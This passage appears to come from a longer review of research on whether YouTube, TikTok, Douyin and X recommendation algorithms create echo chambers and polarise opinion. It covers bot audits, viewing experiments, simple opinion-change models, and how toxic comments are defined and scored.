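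The evidence that recommendations become more extreme is much weaker. Over the 20 steps, the average slant of like-minded videos moved from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts. With so many accounts, even shifts this small are statistically significant. The 2022 preprint reported slightly larger shifts, such as +0.78 to +0.83, and concluded that YouTube directs people to "increasingly radical content". In the published abstract, the team softened this conclusion and reported no meaningful increase in extremity.

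Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from a list of 4,150 problematic channels. These rose from 1.2% of recommendations at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of accounts received at least one. A small percentage at each step can produce a total that large. If 2% of recommendations are problematic at each of 20 steps, and the steps are independent, an account has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of receiving at least one. The list is broad, with categories for socialists, religious conservatives and critics of social justice activism as well as QAnon and white identitarian channels.

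These accounts only followed recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compared that behaviour with what real people watched. The researchers took viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen had tracked from October 2021 to December 2022. For each of 125 people, mostly heavy viewers of far-right videos, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations instead, one choosing the top "up next" video, another a random video from the sidebar and the third a random video from the homepage.

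The accounts that relied on YouTube's recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than the people they had copied. The gap was small for viewers of centrist videos, and it grew by 0.002 to 0.003 points of partisanship for each far-right video among the first 60. Thirty such videos would widen it by 0.06 to 0.09 points, about one standard deviation of the team's video scores. The gap stayed about the same as the accounts watched more videos.

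A second experiment tested how long a far-right history affects YouTube's recommendations. Accounts watched 30 videos from far-right viewers' histories, then switched to videos from a moderate viewer's history. After about 30 of those, their sidebar recommendations looked like a moderate viewer's. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. Extending the far-right history to 120 videos slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar. A person can apparently leave a partisan niche on YouTube within days if they watch something else.

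Hosseinmardi and colleagues compressed months of viewing by the accounts into two or three days, and YouTube may respond differently at a normal pace. They also gave every video the score of its channel. Haroon and colleagues scored videos individually because a channel's videos can vary a great deal. CNN, for instance, has carried videos that circulated mainly on the right.

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about which political side YouTube favours. Haroon and colleagues trained some accounts on an even mix, with 40% very-left and 40% very-right videos, and got homepages that leaned heavily to the right. A YouTube audit published the same year found a left-leaning skew, according to *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, a later paper by the researchers who ran it. Such results depend on which videos researchers use for training and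 how they decide what counts as left or right.

All of this work predates the language-model system that YouTube introduced in 2025 to find videos it might recommend, and most of it concerns long videos. A 2025 audit of YouTube Shorts by Cakmak and colleagues started from videos about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election, and found that the recommendations quickly moved to entertainment and other non-political topics.

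### TikTok's treatment of different topics

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (March 2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues reported how TikTok's feed responds to five topics: the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change, US politics and, as a neutral comparison, cooking. They ran 68 accounts through US servers, 64 in September 2025 and four in January 2026. Every topic except cooking had accounts on both sides, such as flat-earth believers and debunkers.

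Each account began by searching for its topic and watching, liking and bookmarking 25 videos that matched its views. A day later it started scrolling the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommendations, for up to an hour a day. Most accounts did this for 15 days. A language model, GPT-4.1, used each video's description and a transcript of its sound to classify whether it suited the account. If it did, the account watched to the end, liked and bookmarked it. If not, the account moved on after a second or two. On a test set labelled by people, the model identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the stance at least 90% of the time. The accounts were shown more than 80,000 different videos.

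The team trained half of the 64 September accounts on cooking as well as their polarising topic. Videos on either topic soon made up about 70% of these accounts' feeds, but nearly all of those videos were about cooking. Training the accounts on the polarising topic again after three days made almost no difference.

The other 32 accounts trained only on a polarising topic, with eight accounts per topic. They still liked any cooking video that turned up. Their feeds diverged widely:

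| Topic | Videos on the topic, all eight accounts | What happened to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | The topic barely appeared, and cooking took over |
| Vaccination | 126 | A few videos at the start, then mostly cooking towards the end |
| Flat Earth | 735 | The topic grew at first, but cooking dominated after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Politics stayed ahead throughout, with cooking at about a quarter |

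A politics account therefore received about 43 political videos a day, while the climate accounts together averaged one relevant video every two and a half days. Pecher and colleagues call the pattern for the other three topics a neutralising effect. Popularity does not obviously explain the difference, since the main vaccine hashtags were about as common as the political ones.

The accounts' own likes contributed to this effect. Each like for a cooking video led TikTok to recommend more, as in the two-topic feedback loop, so a topic that started with few videos in the feed was likely to be crowded out. An account that liked only vaccine videos might have kept receiving them for longer. TikTok's moderation may also have contributed. When the team tested search phrases, the app often refused those about climate change and showed a notice that the topic was unavailable.

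Political accounts mostly got videos from their own side and only occasionally from the other. TikTok treated the two sides about equally, and the mix did not become more one-sided over the 15 days. Accounts that supported the flat-earth theory also got mainly videos that agreed with them. Over that period, accounts trained on videos debunking the theory saw only about eight videos on the subject, and anti-vaccine accounts saw about two about vaccines. These are too few to support any conclusion about stance.

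The four accounts from January 2026 were trained equally on videos for and against Donald Trump and kept liking both. Their political recommendations leaned strongly against him, and the lean increased slightly over nine days, from about −0.7 to −0.8 on the team's scale from −1 (every political video opposes the right) to +1 (every one supports it). This is equivalent to the share of political videos opposing the right rising from about 85% to 90%. Pecher and colleagues suggest that news events at the time may be responsible, and four accounts are too few to rule this out.

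### The 2024 election and the shelf life of audits

An earlier and larger audit found that TikTok's recommendations leaned the other way. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues created 21 accounts a week from the end of April to early November 2024 and made them appear to be in New York, Texas and Georgia. Partisan accounts played up to 400 videos from one side over a day, then videos from the For You feed for six days. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*.

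The 323 runs that met the team's standards produced 284,093 recommendations. Accounts trained on one party's videos were still shown some from the other side. Republican accounts received about 11.8% more videos from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side than Republican accounts did. Most of the imbalance came from videos attacking the other party, so Democratic accounts in particular were shown hostile material about their own party's politicians.

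Partisan feeds became more partisan over the 27 weeks as the election approached, perhaps because people were posting more partisan videos. The accounts were new each week, so the increase did not come from individual accounts' feeds becoming more extreme over time.

Ibrahim and colleagues then checked whether Republican videos were just more popular. They built 48 hypothetical feeds that chose videos by likes, comments, shares, follower numbers and similar measures. None came close to the real Republican lean, and most leaned Democratic. TikTok also ranks by signals that outsiders can't see, such as how long people watch. The team calculated that a hidden signal could explain the result only if it differed between the parties' videos by 98 times as much as likes do. How strong this evidence is depends on the size of the gap in likes. The analysis also covers only the roughly 23% of videos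 that had an English transcript, although a check on a sample of the others found no significant difference in their partisan mix.

Donated viewing histories suggest that TikTok personalises feeds less than either audit implied. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou and colleagues, 2024) used 9.2 million recommendations from 347 users. A companion study, *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), estimated that between a third and a half of the first 1,000 videos people saw reflected TikTok's predictions of what they liked. In the audit by Pecher and colleagues, videos matching an account's topics often made up 70% or 80% of the feed. Real people are probably harder to predict than an account limited to politics and cooking, because they have many interests and rarely like every video that suits them.

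Results from one TikTok audit may not last until the next. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the five-topic audit, tried to reproduce earlier studies with little success and found that one-off results often held only in the short term. People post about different things over time, and platforms change their software and get better at detecting automated accounts. After 11 November 2024, TikTok's detection stopped Ibrahim and colleagues from collecting data they had planned to gather until January. The Republican lean of 2024 and the anti-Trump lean of January 2026 may both be accurate for their dates, but neither can safely be assumed to describe TikTok in December 2026.

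### Like-minded commenters on Douyin and Bilibili

In *Echo chamber effects on short video platforms*, Gao, Liu and Gao (2023) compared comments on the Chinese platforms Douyin, Bilibili and TikTok. They used the most discussed videos about three events of summer 2022: the 25th anniversary of Hong Kong's return to China, Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and a new song by the pop star Jay Chou. They treated people who commented on the same two videos as a group and used language models to score whether each comment was positive or negative and whether it agreed or disagreed.

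For every group they calculated

H = 1 − |S − O| / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporters and O the number of opponents. A group with five of each scores 1, and a group with nine supporters and one opponent scores 0.2. On Douyin and Bilibili the average was below 0.4, which means that the typical group was more lopsided than four to one. Groups on TikTok were much more mixed.

The paper calls all these groups echo chambers, a definition so broad that echo chambers are almost impossible to avoid. On both Douyin and TikTok, more than 400 of the 435 possible pairs among each topic's thirty videos had commenters in common. The lopsidedness of opinion is more informative, but it has several possible causes. Chinese commenters may largely agree about Hong Kong, moderators may delete dissent, and fans of Jay Chou may have little reason to argue under his new song. Gao and colleagues attribute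 TikTok's variety to its mix of languages and cultures. If they are right, the audience matters a great deal, because Douyin and TikTok have a similar design. The researchers did not observe anyone's feed, so they can't tell whether Douyin's recommendations brought the like-minded commenters together.

An older comparison of platforms had similar results. *Users Polarization on Facebook and Youtube* (Bessi, Zollo and colleagues, 2016) compared the Facebook and YouTube commenters on about 17,000 YouTube videos that science and conspiracy pages had posted on Facebook between 2010 and 2014. Facebook at that time favoured posts from friends and posts with many reactions, whereas YouTube favoured videos that kept people watching. Yet 93.6% of the commenters on Facebook and 87.8% of those on YouTube left more than 95% of their comments on one kind of video. A statistical model trained on Facebook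 users' first 50 comments could predict which YouTube users would settle in the science camp, the conspiracy camp or neither, with about 80% accuracy or better for each.

Bessi and colleagues conclude that content matters more than algorithms. Their result is evidence against the idea that these clusters depend on the details of one ranking system. But both systems personalised what people saw, and two different ways of matching videos to past behaviour could produce the same clusters. A platform with no personalisation would have been a better comparison.

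### How much is the algorithm's doing

The two big YouTube experiments seem to disagree about how much the algorithm contributes, mainly because they use different baselines. Suppose that right-wing videos make up 70% of what a woman watches. For an automated account that copies her history and then follows YouTube's recommendations, the share is 50%, and for an account trained on centrist videos it is 20%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the findings. An audit like that of Haroon and colleagues compares 50% with 20%, so it finds that her history adds 30 points to what YouTube recommends. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compare 50% with 70%, so they find that recommendations lower the share by 20 points, and they attribute the rest to her preferences.

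Neither comparison shows what she would watch on a YouTube without personalised recommendations. If 60% of that viewing were right-wing, recommendations would be adding 10 points to the right-wing share of her viewing, even though an account that followed them blindly would watch less right-wing material than she does. This is possible because she picks the right-wing videos out of a more varied list, and she might never have found some of them by herself. The study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore counts as "preference" some choices that recommendations made possible.

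Browser tracking divides responsibility differently, by how people reached each video. In that data, 40% of extreme views came through recommendations. That figure overstates the algorithm's effect if people would have searched for many of those videos anyway, and understates it if recommendations led them to channels they later visited directly. Comment clusters, like those on Douyin and Bilibili, don't separate the algorithm's effect from people's own choices.

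TikTok viewers don't pick videos from a list, but the audits show that much still depends on their reactions. TikTok supplied a narrow feed in both audits, and it lasted only when the accounts kept responding in ways that favoured similar videos. After their training, the accounts run by Ibrahim and colleagues only watched what came up. The share of political videos in their feeds spiked and then declined, although it stayed above that of untrained accounts. The political accounts run by Pecher and colleagues kept liking videos that suited them and skipping most others, and their feeds stayed full of politics for 15 days.

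## Whether one-sided viewing polarises opinion

Pecher and colleagues showed that TikTok kept sending political videos to automated accounts that liked them. Because those accounts have no opinions, the study could not show whether two weeks of such a feed would harden a real person's views. In experiments that changed what people saw, opinions usually moved very little. The clearest change in how people felt about their opponents came from changing the amount of hostile content, not the balance between the two sides. Some researchers nevertheless treat the polarising effect as settled. *The evolving study of political polarization* (2026), for example, calls Twitter, TikTok and YouTube "engines of polarization".

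### How one-sided viewing could harden opinions

The simplest explanation of how one-sided viewing could polarise opinion is that viewers hear more arguments for their own side and none against it. Someone who leans towards gun control may know three reasons for it and two against. If a feed of like-minded videos adds only reasons in favour, she becomes surer of her view and supports stricter laws than before. *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* (2021) describes a common version of echo chamber theory along these lines.

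Social comparison can have the same effect without any new arguments. People who take pride in supporting a cause often want to be at least as committed as its other supporters. If the comments under a video show that most of its fans want to ban handguns, a viewer who only wanted background checks may move towards supporting a ban to match their commitment. Psychologists first studied these processes in discussion groups. Members often left with more extreme versions of the views they had shared at the start, which psychologists called group polarisation. Social comparison is weaker on a video feed, because someone who watches alone and never opens the comments hears arguments but has few people to compare herself with.

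Biased assimilation is the tendency to accept evidence for one's own side and look for faults in evidence for the other. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, students who supported or opposed the death penalty read the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing and said afterwards that its view had grown stronger. If viewers respond to videos this way, a balanced feed could polarise them too, and adding variety would not help.

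### Three people and one equation

A simple model of opinion change shows which assumptions matter:

new opinion = old opinion + m × (s − old opinion)

Here s is the position a person hears and m is the fraction of the distance she moves towards it. Suppose opinions on gun control run from −10 (strongly against) to +10 (strongly for). Three supporters, Anna, Ben and Carla, are at +2, +4 and +6, and three opponents are at −2, −4 and −6. If the supporters hear only their own side, s is their average, +4. With m = 0.5, Anna moves to 2 + 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 3. The table shows the supporters after one round in four situations. The opponents move by the same amounts in the opposite direction.

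| | Start | Hears own side | Hears everyone | Watches videos at +9 | Recoils from opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +2 | +3 | +1 | +5.5 | +3.5 |
| Ben | +4 | +4 | +2 | +6.5 | +6 |
| Carla | +6 | +5 | +3 | +7.5 | +8.5 |
| **Average** | +4 | +4 | +2 | +6.5 | +6 |

Supporters who hear only their own side grow more alike, but their average stays at +4 and nobody passes +6. The bubble keeps the gap between the camps at eight points, whereas hearing everyone would halve it. In the model, the gap widens only if videos are more extreme than their viewers or if m is negative, which makes people move away from what they hear. In the last column, m is −0.25 and s is the opponents' average, −4.

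Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam, interviewed by Hendrix (2022) in *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*, said that researchers who build such models have puzzled for decades over how a society polarises when people who talk one to one tend to move closer together. Video platforms offer one possible answer, because a single commentator at +9 can reach a million viewers at +2. How much this matters depends on m, which only experiments on real people can measure.

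### Polarisation without bubbles

Törnberg (2022), in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting*, proposes a different explanation, which holds even if everyone becomes more like the people they talk to. In a town where people mostly deal with their neighbours, two women may vote for different parties but support the same football team and agree about the local school, so no single division splits the town. Online, people deal with strangers from everywhere, and their other differences gradually line up with party, until a person's car or favourite sport is a clue to how she votes. Törnberg calls this sorting, and it can divide a country into two hostile camps without making anyone's opinion on a particular issue more extreme.

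Under this mechanism, affective polarisation arises without filter bubbles and worsens with more contact with outsiders. In the University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022), Törnberg compares social media to the island in *Lord of the Flies*, where separate groups form and then fight. If he is right, platforms could still cause polarisation even though evidence for echo chambers is weak. He told Hendrix that Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Facebook's parent company Meta, had overlooked this when he defended the company by citing thin evidence for filter bubbles.

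Törnberg's evidence for the mechanism is a simulation, and sorting has different triggers in other simulations. In *Attraction by pairwise coherence explains the emergence of ideological sorting* (2024), views on unrelated issues lined up only if the simulated people favoured members of their own group whose opinions were politically consistent, as well as people with similar opinions. The study compared its model with 24,035 real opinions on 67 topics. In a newer model, reported by Petrova in *A computational model explains the sudden rise in societal division* (2026), society splits into camps once people have more than a certain number of social ties.

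Törnberg also assumes that opponents meet online, which may be less true than it was in 2022. *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (2026) describes research showing that entire platforms now attract ideologically distinct audiences. People who have moved to a platform full of allies will meet fewer opponents there.

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested the effects of seeing opposing views on Twitter, a text platform. They surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random selection of these users $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent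 voices on the opposing side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the messages.

Republicans in the treatment group became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale of opinions about ten policy statements. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The paper also estimates a shift of 0.31 points for Republicans who answered some of the weekly questions correctly and 0.60 points for those who answered all of them correctly. These larger figures mostly come from attributing the same overall shift to fewer people, so they are not separate evidence that more exposure has more effect. For example, 121 of the 316 Republicans in the treatment group were in the 0.31 category, and 0.12 divided by 121/316 is about 0.31.

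The result fits a negative m for Republicans, but Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused it. Their participants may have reacted against prominent liberals in particular, or simply against a month of extra politics. Because the study averaged ten policy opinions, we also cannot tell whether people took a harder line on issues where they were already conservative or sorted, meaning that they adopted their party's position on issues where they had not held it before.

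By contrast, a second experiment on a text platform found that two months of news from opposing outlets on Facebook reduced affective polarisation, according to *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (2022). The first experiment used messages from partisan figures and measured policy opinions, while the second used news and measured feelings about opponents. Together they suggest that contact with the other side can backfire or help, perhaps depending on who is speaking.

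### Four experiments on a copy of YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, published in February 2025 by Naijia Liu, Xinlan Emily Hu and colleagues, tested one-sided viewing directly. The team built a site that looked and worked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it, with 8,883 Americans in total:

| Study | Started | Issue | Participants | What the researchers varied |
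|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2021 | Gun control | 2,583 | Slanted or balanced recommendations |
| 2 | April 2022 | Minimum wage | 2,442 | Slanted or balanced recommendations |
| 3 | April 2022 | Minimum wage | 2,826 | Slanted or balanced recommendations |
| 4 | May 2024 | Minimum wage | 1,032 | Constant or increasing extremity |

In the first three studies, participants answered a survey and visited the site a week later. The site played a video chosen by the researchers, then offered four more, from which participants picked one based on its thumbnail, channel name and view count. They could choose four times, for a total of five videos, and had to watch at least 30 seconds of each. The videos and the links between them came from YouTube's recommendations. A slanted feed offered three videos on the same side as the last one and one on the other side. A balanced feed offered two from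 each side. After watching, participants took the survey again.

The researchers divided people into liberals, moderates and conservatives by their initial opinions on the issue. Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side, while moderates began with one from a randomly chosen side. The main outcome was the average of each person's answers to five or eight policy questions, on an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

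The slanted feed led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often. It also led moderates who began with a liberal video to stay 7.3 minutes longer in Study 3, and those who began with a conservative video to leave 4.9 minutes sooner in Study 1.

Opinions on policy almost never changed. Both exceptions were in Study 3, where the slanted feed made conservatives 0.03 points more conservative, and moderates who had begun with a conservative video 0.05 points more conservative. Liu and colleagues calculate that 0.04 points on Study 1's index is equivalent to 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question. The exceptions may be real, since opinions on the minimum wage divide less neatly by party than opinions on guns and could be easier to move. But Study 2 also covered the minimum wage and found no change in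 opinion. Nearly all the effects on trust in the media and on affective polarisation were also indistinguishable from zero.

The first three studies were large enough to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the true effect was 0.02 to 0.04 points on the policy index, depending on the study. They could easily have missed a smaller effect, so these results rule out a large immediate effect but not a tiny one that might build up over time.

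The two feeds also differed less than "three to one" suggests, because the slanted feed matched its recommendations to the last video watched, not to the viewer's politics. A liberal who picked the one conservative video on offer was next shown three conservative videos and one liberal one. Someone who began with a liberal video and then chose at random would have a 75% chance of picking a liberal video the first time, then 62.5%, 56% and 53%. The average is about 62%, compared with 50% in the balanced feed. Over four choices, that 12-point difference amounts to about half a video. Conservatives' viewing shifted by about that much, while liberals' shifted by 6 points, or a quarter of a video.

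This makes the lack of attitude change less surprising. The finding is still about YouTube, where people choose from a list and can ignore a slant. Participants picked videos from their own side only 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict, possibly because they couldn't always recognise their own side from the thumbnails. In a separate test, people guessed a video's political leaning better than chance but far less accurately than a language model, which was right 84% of the time. TikTok doesn't ask viewers to choose from a list, so the same slant could change their viewing more there.

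The first video did affect the opinions of moderates who were given the slanted feed. Those who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. With the balanced feed, the first video had no detectable effect on opinions or later choices. Some of the estimated effects of the first video were two or three times as large as the smallest effect of the feed that the study could reliably detect. The experiment could therefore detect persuasion, which appeared when comparing people who had watched different sides.

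Study 4 tested rabbit holes by removing choice, as autoplay does. Each person watched a fixed sequence of videos on one side of the minimum wage debate, which either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The team had to construct the increasingly extreme sequences because, in its analysis of real YouTube recommendations, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. Increasing extremity had no detectable effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives, but which side moderates watched had a modest effect on them. With only 1,032 participants split among several groups, the study was less likely to detect small differences, but it suggests that the side people hear matters more than whether the videos become more extreme.

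### Whether 23 minutes is long enough

Participants in the slanted and balanced feeds spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, whereas the popular account of radicalisation involves months or years of viewing. Liu and colleagues reply that much shorter exposure can change minds. They reviewed a decade of experiments in the journal *PNAS* that measured people's decisions or opinions after showing them something, and found that the median exposure was 101 seconds. In one experiment, political videos averaging 52 seconds changed opinions on immigration and welfare, subjects on which many people have firm views.

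The reply answers the claim that nobody's opinion can change in 23 minutes. It defends the comparison between feeds less convincingly, because persuasion experiments usually compare people who received a message with people who didn't. In this experiment, both groups watched political videos from a mixture of sides, and the mixtures differed by half a video or less. The reply also doesn't address whether small effects accumulate. If each half-hour session moved a viewer's opinion by 0.005 points and the effect lasted, no single session would produce a detectable change, but 20 sessions would move it by 0.1 points. If the effect wore off overnight, the changes wouldn't add up. An experiment that surveys people immediately after they watch can't distinguish between these possibilities.

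Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out long-term effects, or strong effects on a small group of susceptible people. They found no differences by age, education, political interest or YouTube use. They also doubt that a much larger experiment is practical, because they had trouble recruiting enough people willing to spend the time. The longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues, with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, also found no detectable effect on attitudes when nudges made people's news viewing more balanced.

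### Short videos and brain signals

*Exploring the Impact of Opinion Polarization on Short Video Consumption* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports a small experiment in which six days of one-sided short videos changed participants' opinions. The researchers recruited 24 people aged 18 to 25 and chose ten historical or fictional figures, including Isaac Newton, Christopher Columbus and Walter White, the drug-making chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad*. For each figure, they randomly assigned each participant either all favourable or all unfavourable videos. Participants watched 30 one-minute videos from Douyin and Bilibili every day, one about each figure and 20 about other things.

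On a five-point scale, the average rating of figures shown favourably rose from 3.54 to 3.71, and the rating of those shown unfavourably fell from 3.53 to 3.15. The resulting gap of 0.56 points is about 14% of the scale's range. Participants watched at most six minutes of video per figure, far less than the 23 minutes on the copy of YouTube. But they saw only one side, and the researchers had avoided figures on whom they would already have strong opinions. People who have barely thought about Catherine the Great, for example, have little reason to resist a video about her. Even after the field study, both averages were near the middle of the scale, so the videos had pushed opinions apart without making them extreme.

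Before and after the six days, Du and colleagues also recorded participants' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). The signals differed somewhat depending on whether a participant had been watching favourable or unfavourable videos about a figure. The researchers trained a model to tell which kind of videos a participant had seen. They scored it by how often it would rank a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.53 using likes alone, 0.67 using brain signals, 0.66 using participants' own ratings and 0.69 using all three.

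Brain signals therefore contained about as much information about past viewing as people's stated opinions did. They can show that someone reacts differently after one-sided viewing, perhaps without her noticing, but not what she now believes or whether she would insult anyone who disagrees. Du and colleagues interpret some differences as signs of unconscious processing or emotional response, but the same frequencies of brain activity accompany many mental states. The 62 electrodes and five frequency bands also give 310 possible correlations, and about 15 of these would look significant by chance without a correction for multiple tests.

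Likes were a poor measure of how the videos affected opinion. After six days of one-sided videos about a figure, people liked fewer new videos about that figure, whether favourable or not. A platform that judged its influence by likes would have seen people losing interest but missed the change in their opinions.

### Longer experiments on text platforms

The most useful evidence from longer experiments on people's real feeds comes from text platforms. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 US election that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. These users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but their attitudes did not change detectably on any of eight measures, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity. A companion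 study replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and also found no detectable political effects.

Those results do not rule out an earlier effect of the ranking. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out that switching off an algorithm may not undo what it has already done. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to keep that feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before.

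Switching to the algorithmic feed shifted people's political views to the right. People who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. A combined index of political attitudes moved by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, co-author Philine Widmer calls such effects small but notes that they appeared after only seven weeks.

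Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because people had followed more conservative activists while on the algorithmic feed and kept seeing their posts in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out another explanation: people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may react differently to new content. Either way, the lack of an effect when Meta's ranking was switched off is weaker evidence than it first appeared.

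This shift did not require a filter bubble. The algorithm made Democrats' feeds slightly less one-sided, raising the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4% on the chronological feed to 9.3%. For Republicans and independents, that share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%, yet the change in opinions seems to have come mostly from them. Gauthier and colleagues also found no significant change in people's dislike of the other party.

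In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that altering how much hostility people saw did change their dislike of the other party. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The researchers gave 1,256 American users of X a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked every political post for eight warning signs, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these signs made up about a tenth of people's feeds.

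After three days of ordinary use, the extension ran for a week. In one experiment it pushed such posts far down the feed, cutting exposure by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment it added more of them, raising exposure by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer of these posts made them 2.1 points warmer, and seeing more made them 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change equals about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points.

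The hostile posts also changed people's moods while they were reading. In short surveys inside the feed, anger was about five points lower on a 100-point scale among people who saw fewer of these posts and five points higher among those who saw more. The differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Brief anger could still lead to toxic comments, because people write them while using the platform, but the number of replies participants wrote did not change significantly.

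Here, hostile speech increased polarisation, the reverse of the usual argument, so a correlation between polarised users and toxic comments could come from influence in either direction. But Nyhan and colleagues also reduced uncivil language on Facebook and saw no change in affective polarisation. Rude words may matter less than the attacks on opponents and on democratic rules that Piccardi and colleagues targeted, or the reduction on Facebook may have been too small.

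## How toxic speech is defined and measured

Studies of video comments differ widely in which kinds of hostility they count. Cinelli, Pelicon and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of online hate and misinformation*, analysed 1.3 million comments on Italian YouTube videos about COVID-19 and classified most of them as acceptable. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) concluded that YouTube comments were "almost always toxic". Differences in the videos, definitions, scoring tools and cut-offs may each explain part of the gap.

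### What counts as toxic

Researchers use several overlapping terms for hostile comments:

| Term | Usual meaning | Mild example |
|---|---|---|
| Incivility | A disrespectful tone | "Did you even watch the video?" |
| Profanity | Swearing, whether or not it is aimed at anyone | "Damn, what a goal" |
| Insult | A remark that belittles a person or group | "You're a clown" |
| Hate speech | An attack on people for a characteristic such as race, religion or gender | "Women shouldn't review cars" |
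| Threat | A statement that the writer will harm someone | "Say that again and I'll find you" |

*NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats toxicity as the umbrella term for profanity, abuse, bullying and hate speech. Sarcasm counts only when it belittles someone, so a friend's teasing "Nice choice on the movie. I had the best nap of my life" would not be toxic.

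Studies define toxic speech differently. Suppose someone comments "This episode was absolute crap" under a clip from a television series. Cinelli and colleagues would count this as toxic language, under a category they called "inappropriate" for vulgar comments aimed at nobody. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) would consider it acceptable, because they required an insult, slur, threat or harassment directed at a person, group or character. Their study, *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, examined romance-game fans on two text platforms, Weibo and Reddit.

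Hanscom, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *The Toxicity Phenomenon Across Social Media*, propose that toxic speech must have a target and that its author must intend to inflame. By that standard, whether a complaint about a show's episodes is toxic depends on whether the writer wanted to start a fight or get better episodes, which nobody can tell from the text. Many papers don't define toxicity at all. When Hanscom and colleagues searched for recent work on defining toxicity in social media, they found 51 articles, only eight of which offered a definition.

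The most widely used definition comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, which calls a comment toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. But *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw's instructions to its raters were looser, allowing them to label a comment toxic if it met either condition.

### How an automatic scorer works

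A million comments are too many to label by hand, so researchers train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on a smaller set that people have labelled. A rating screen in *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) lists profanity, insults, threats, personal attacks and negativity about someone's identity as signs that a comment is toxic. Several people usually rate each comment, and the majority decides its label. The classifier then learns which patterns of words go with each label.

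The classifier gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1. Researchers choose a threshold, such as 0.7, and count everything above it as toxic. The score estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is, so a mild but obvious insult may score higher than a veiled threat.

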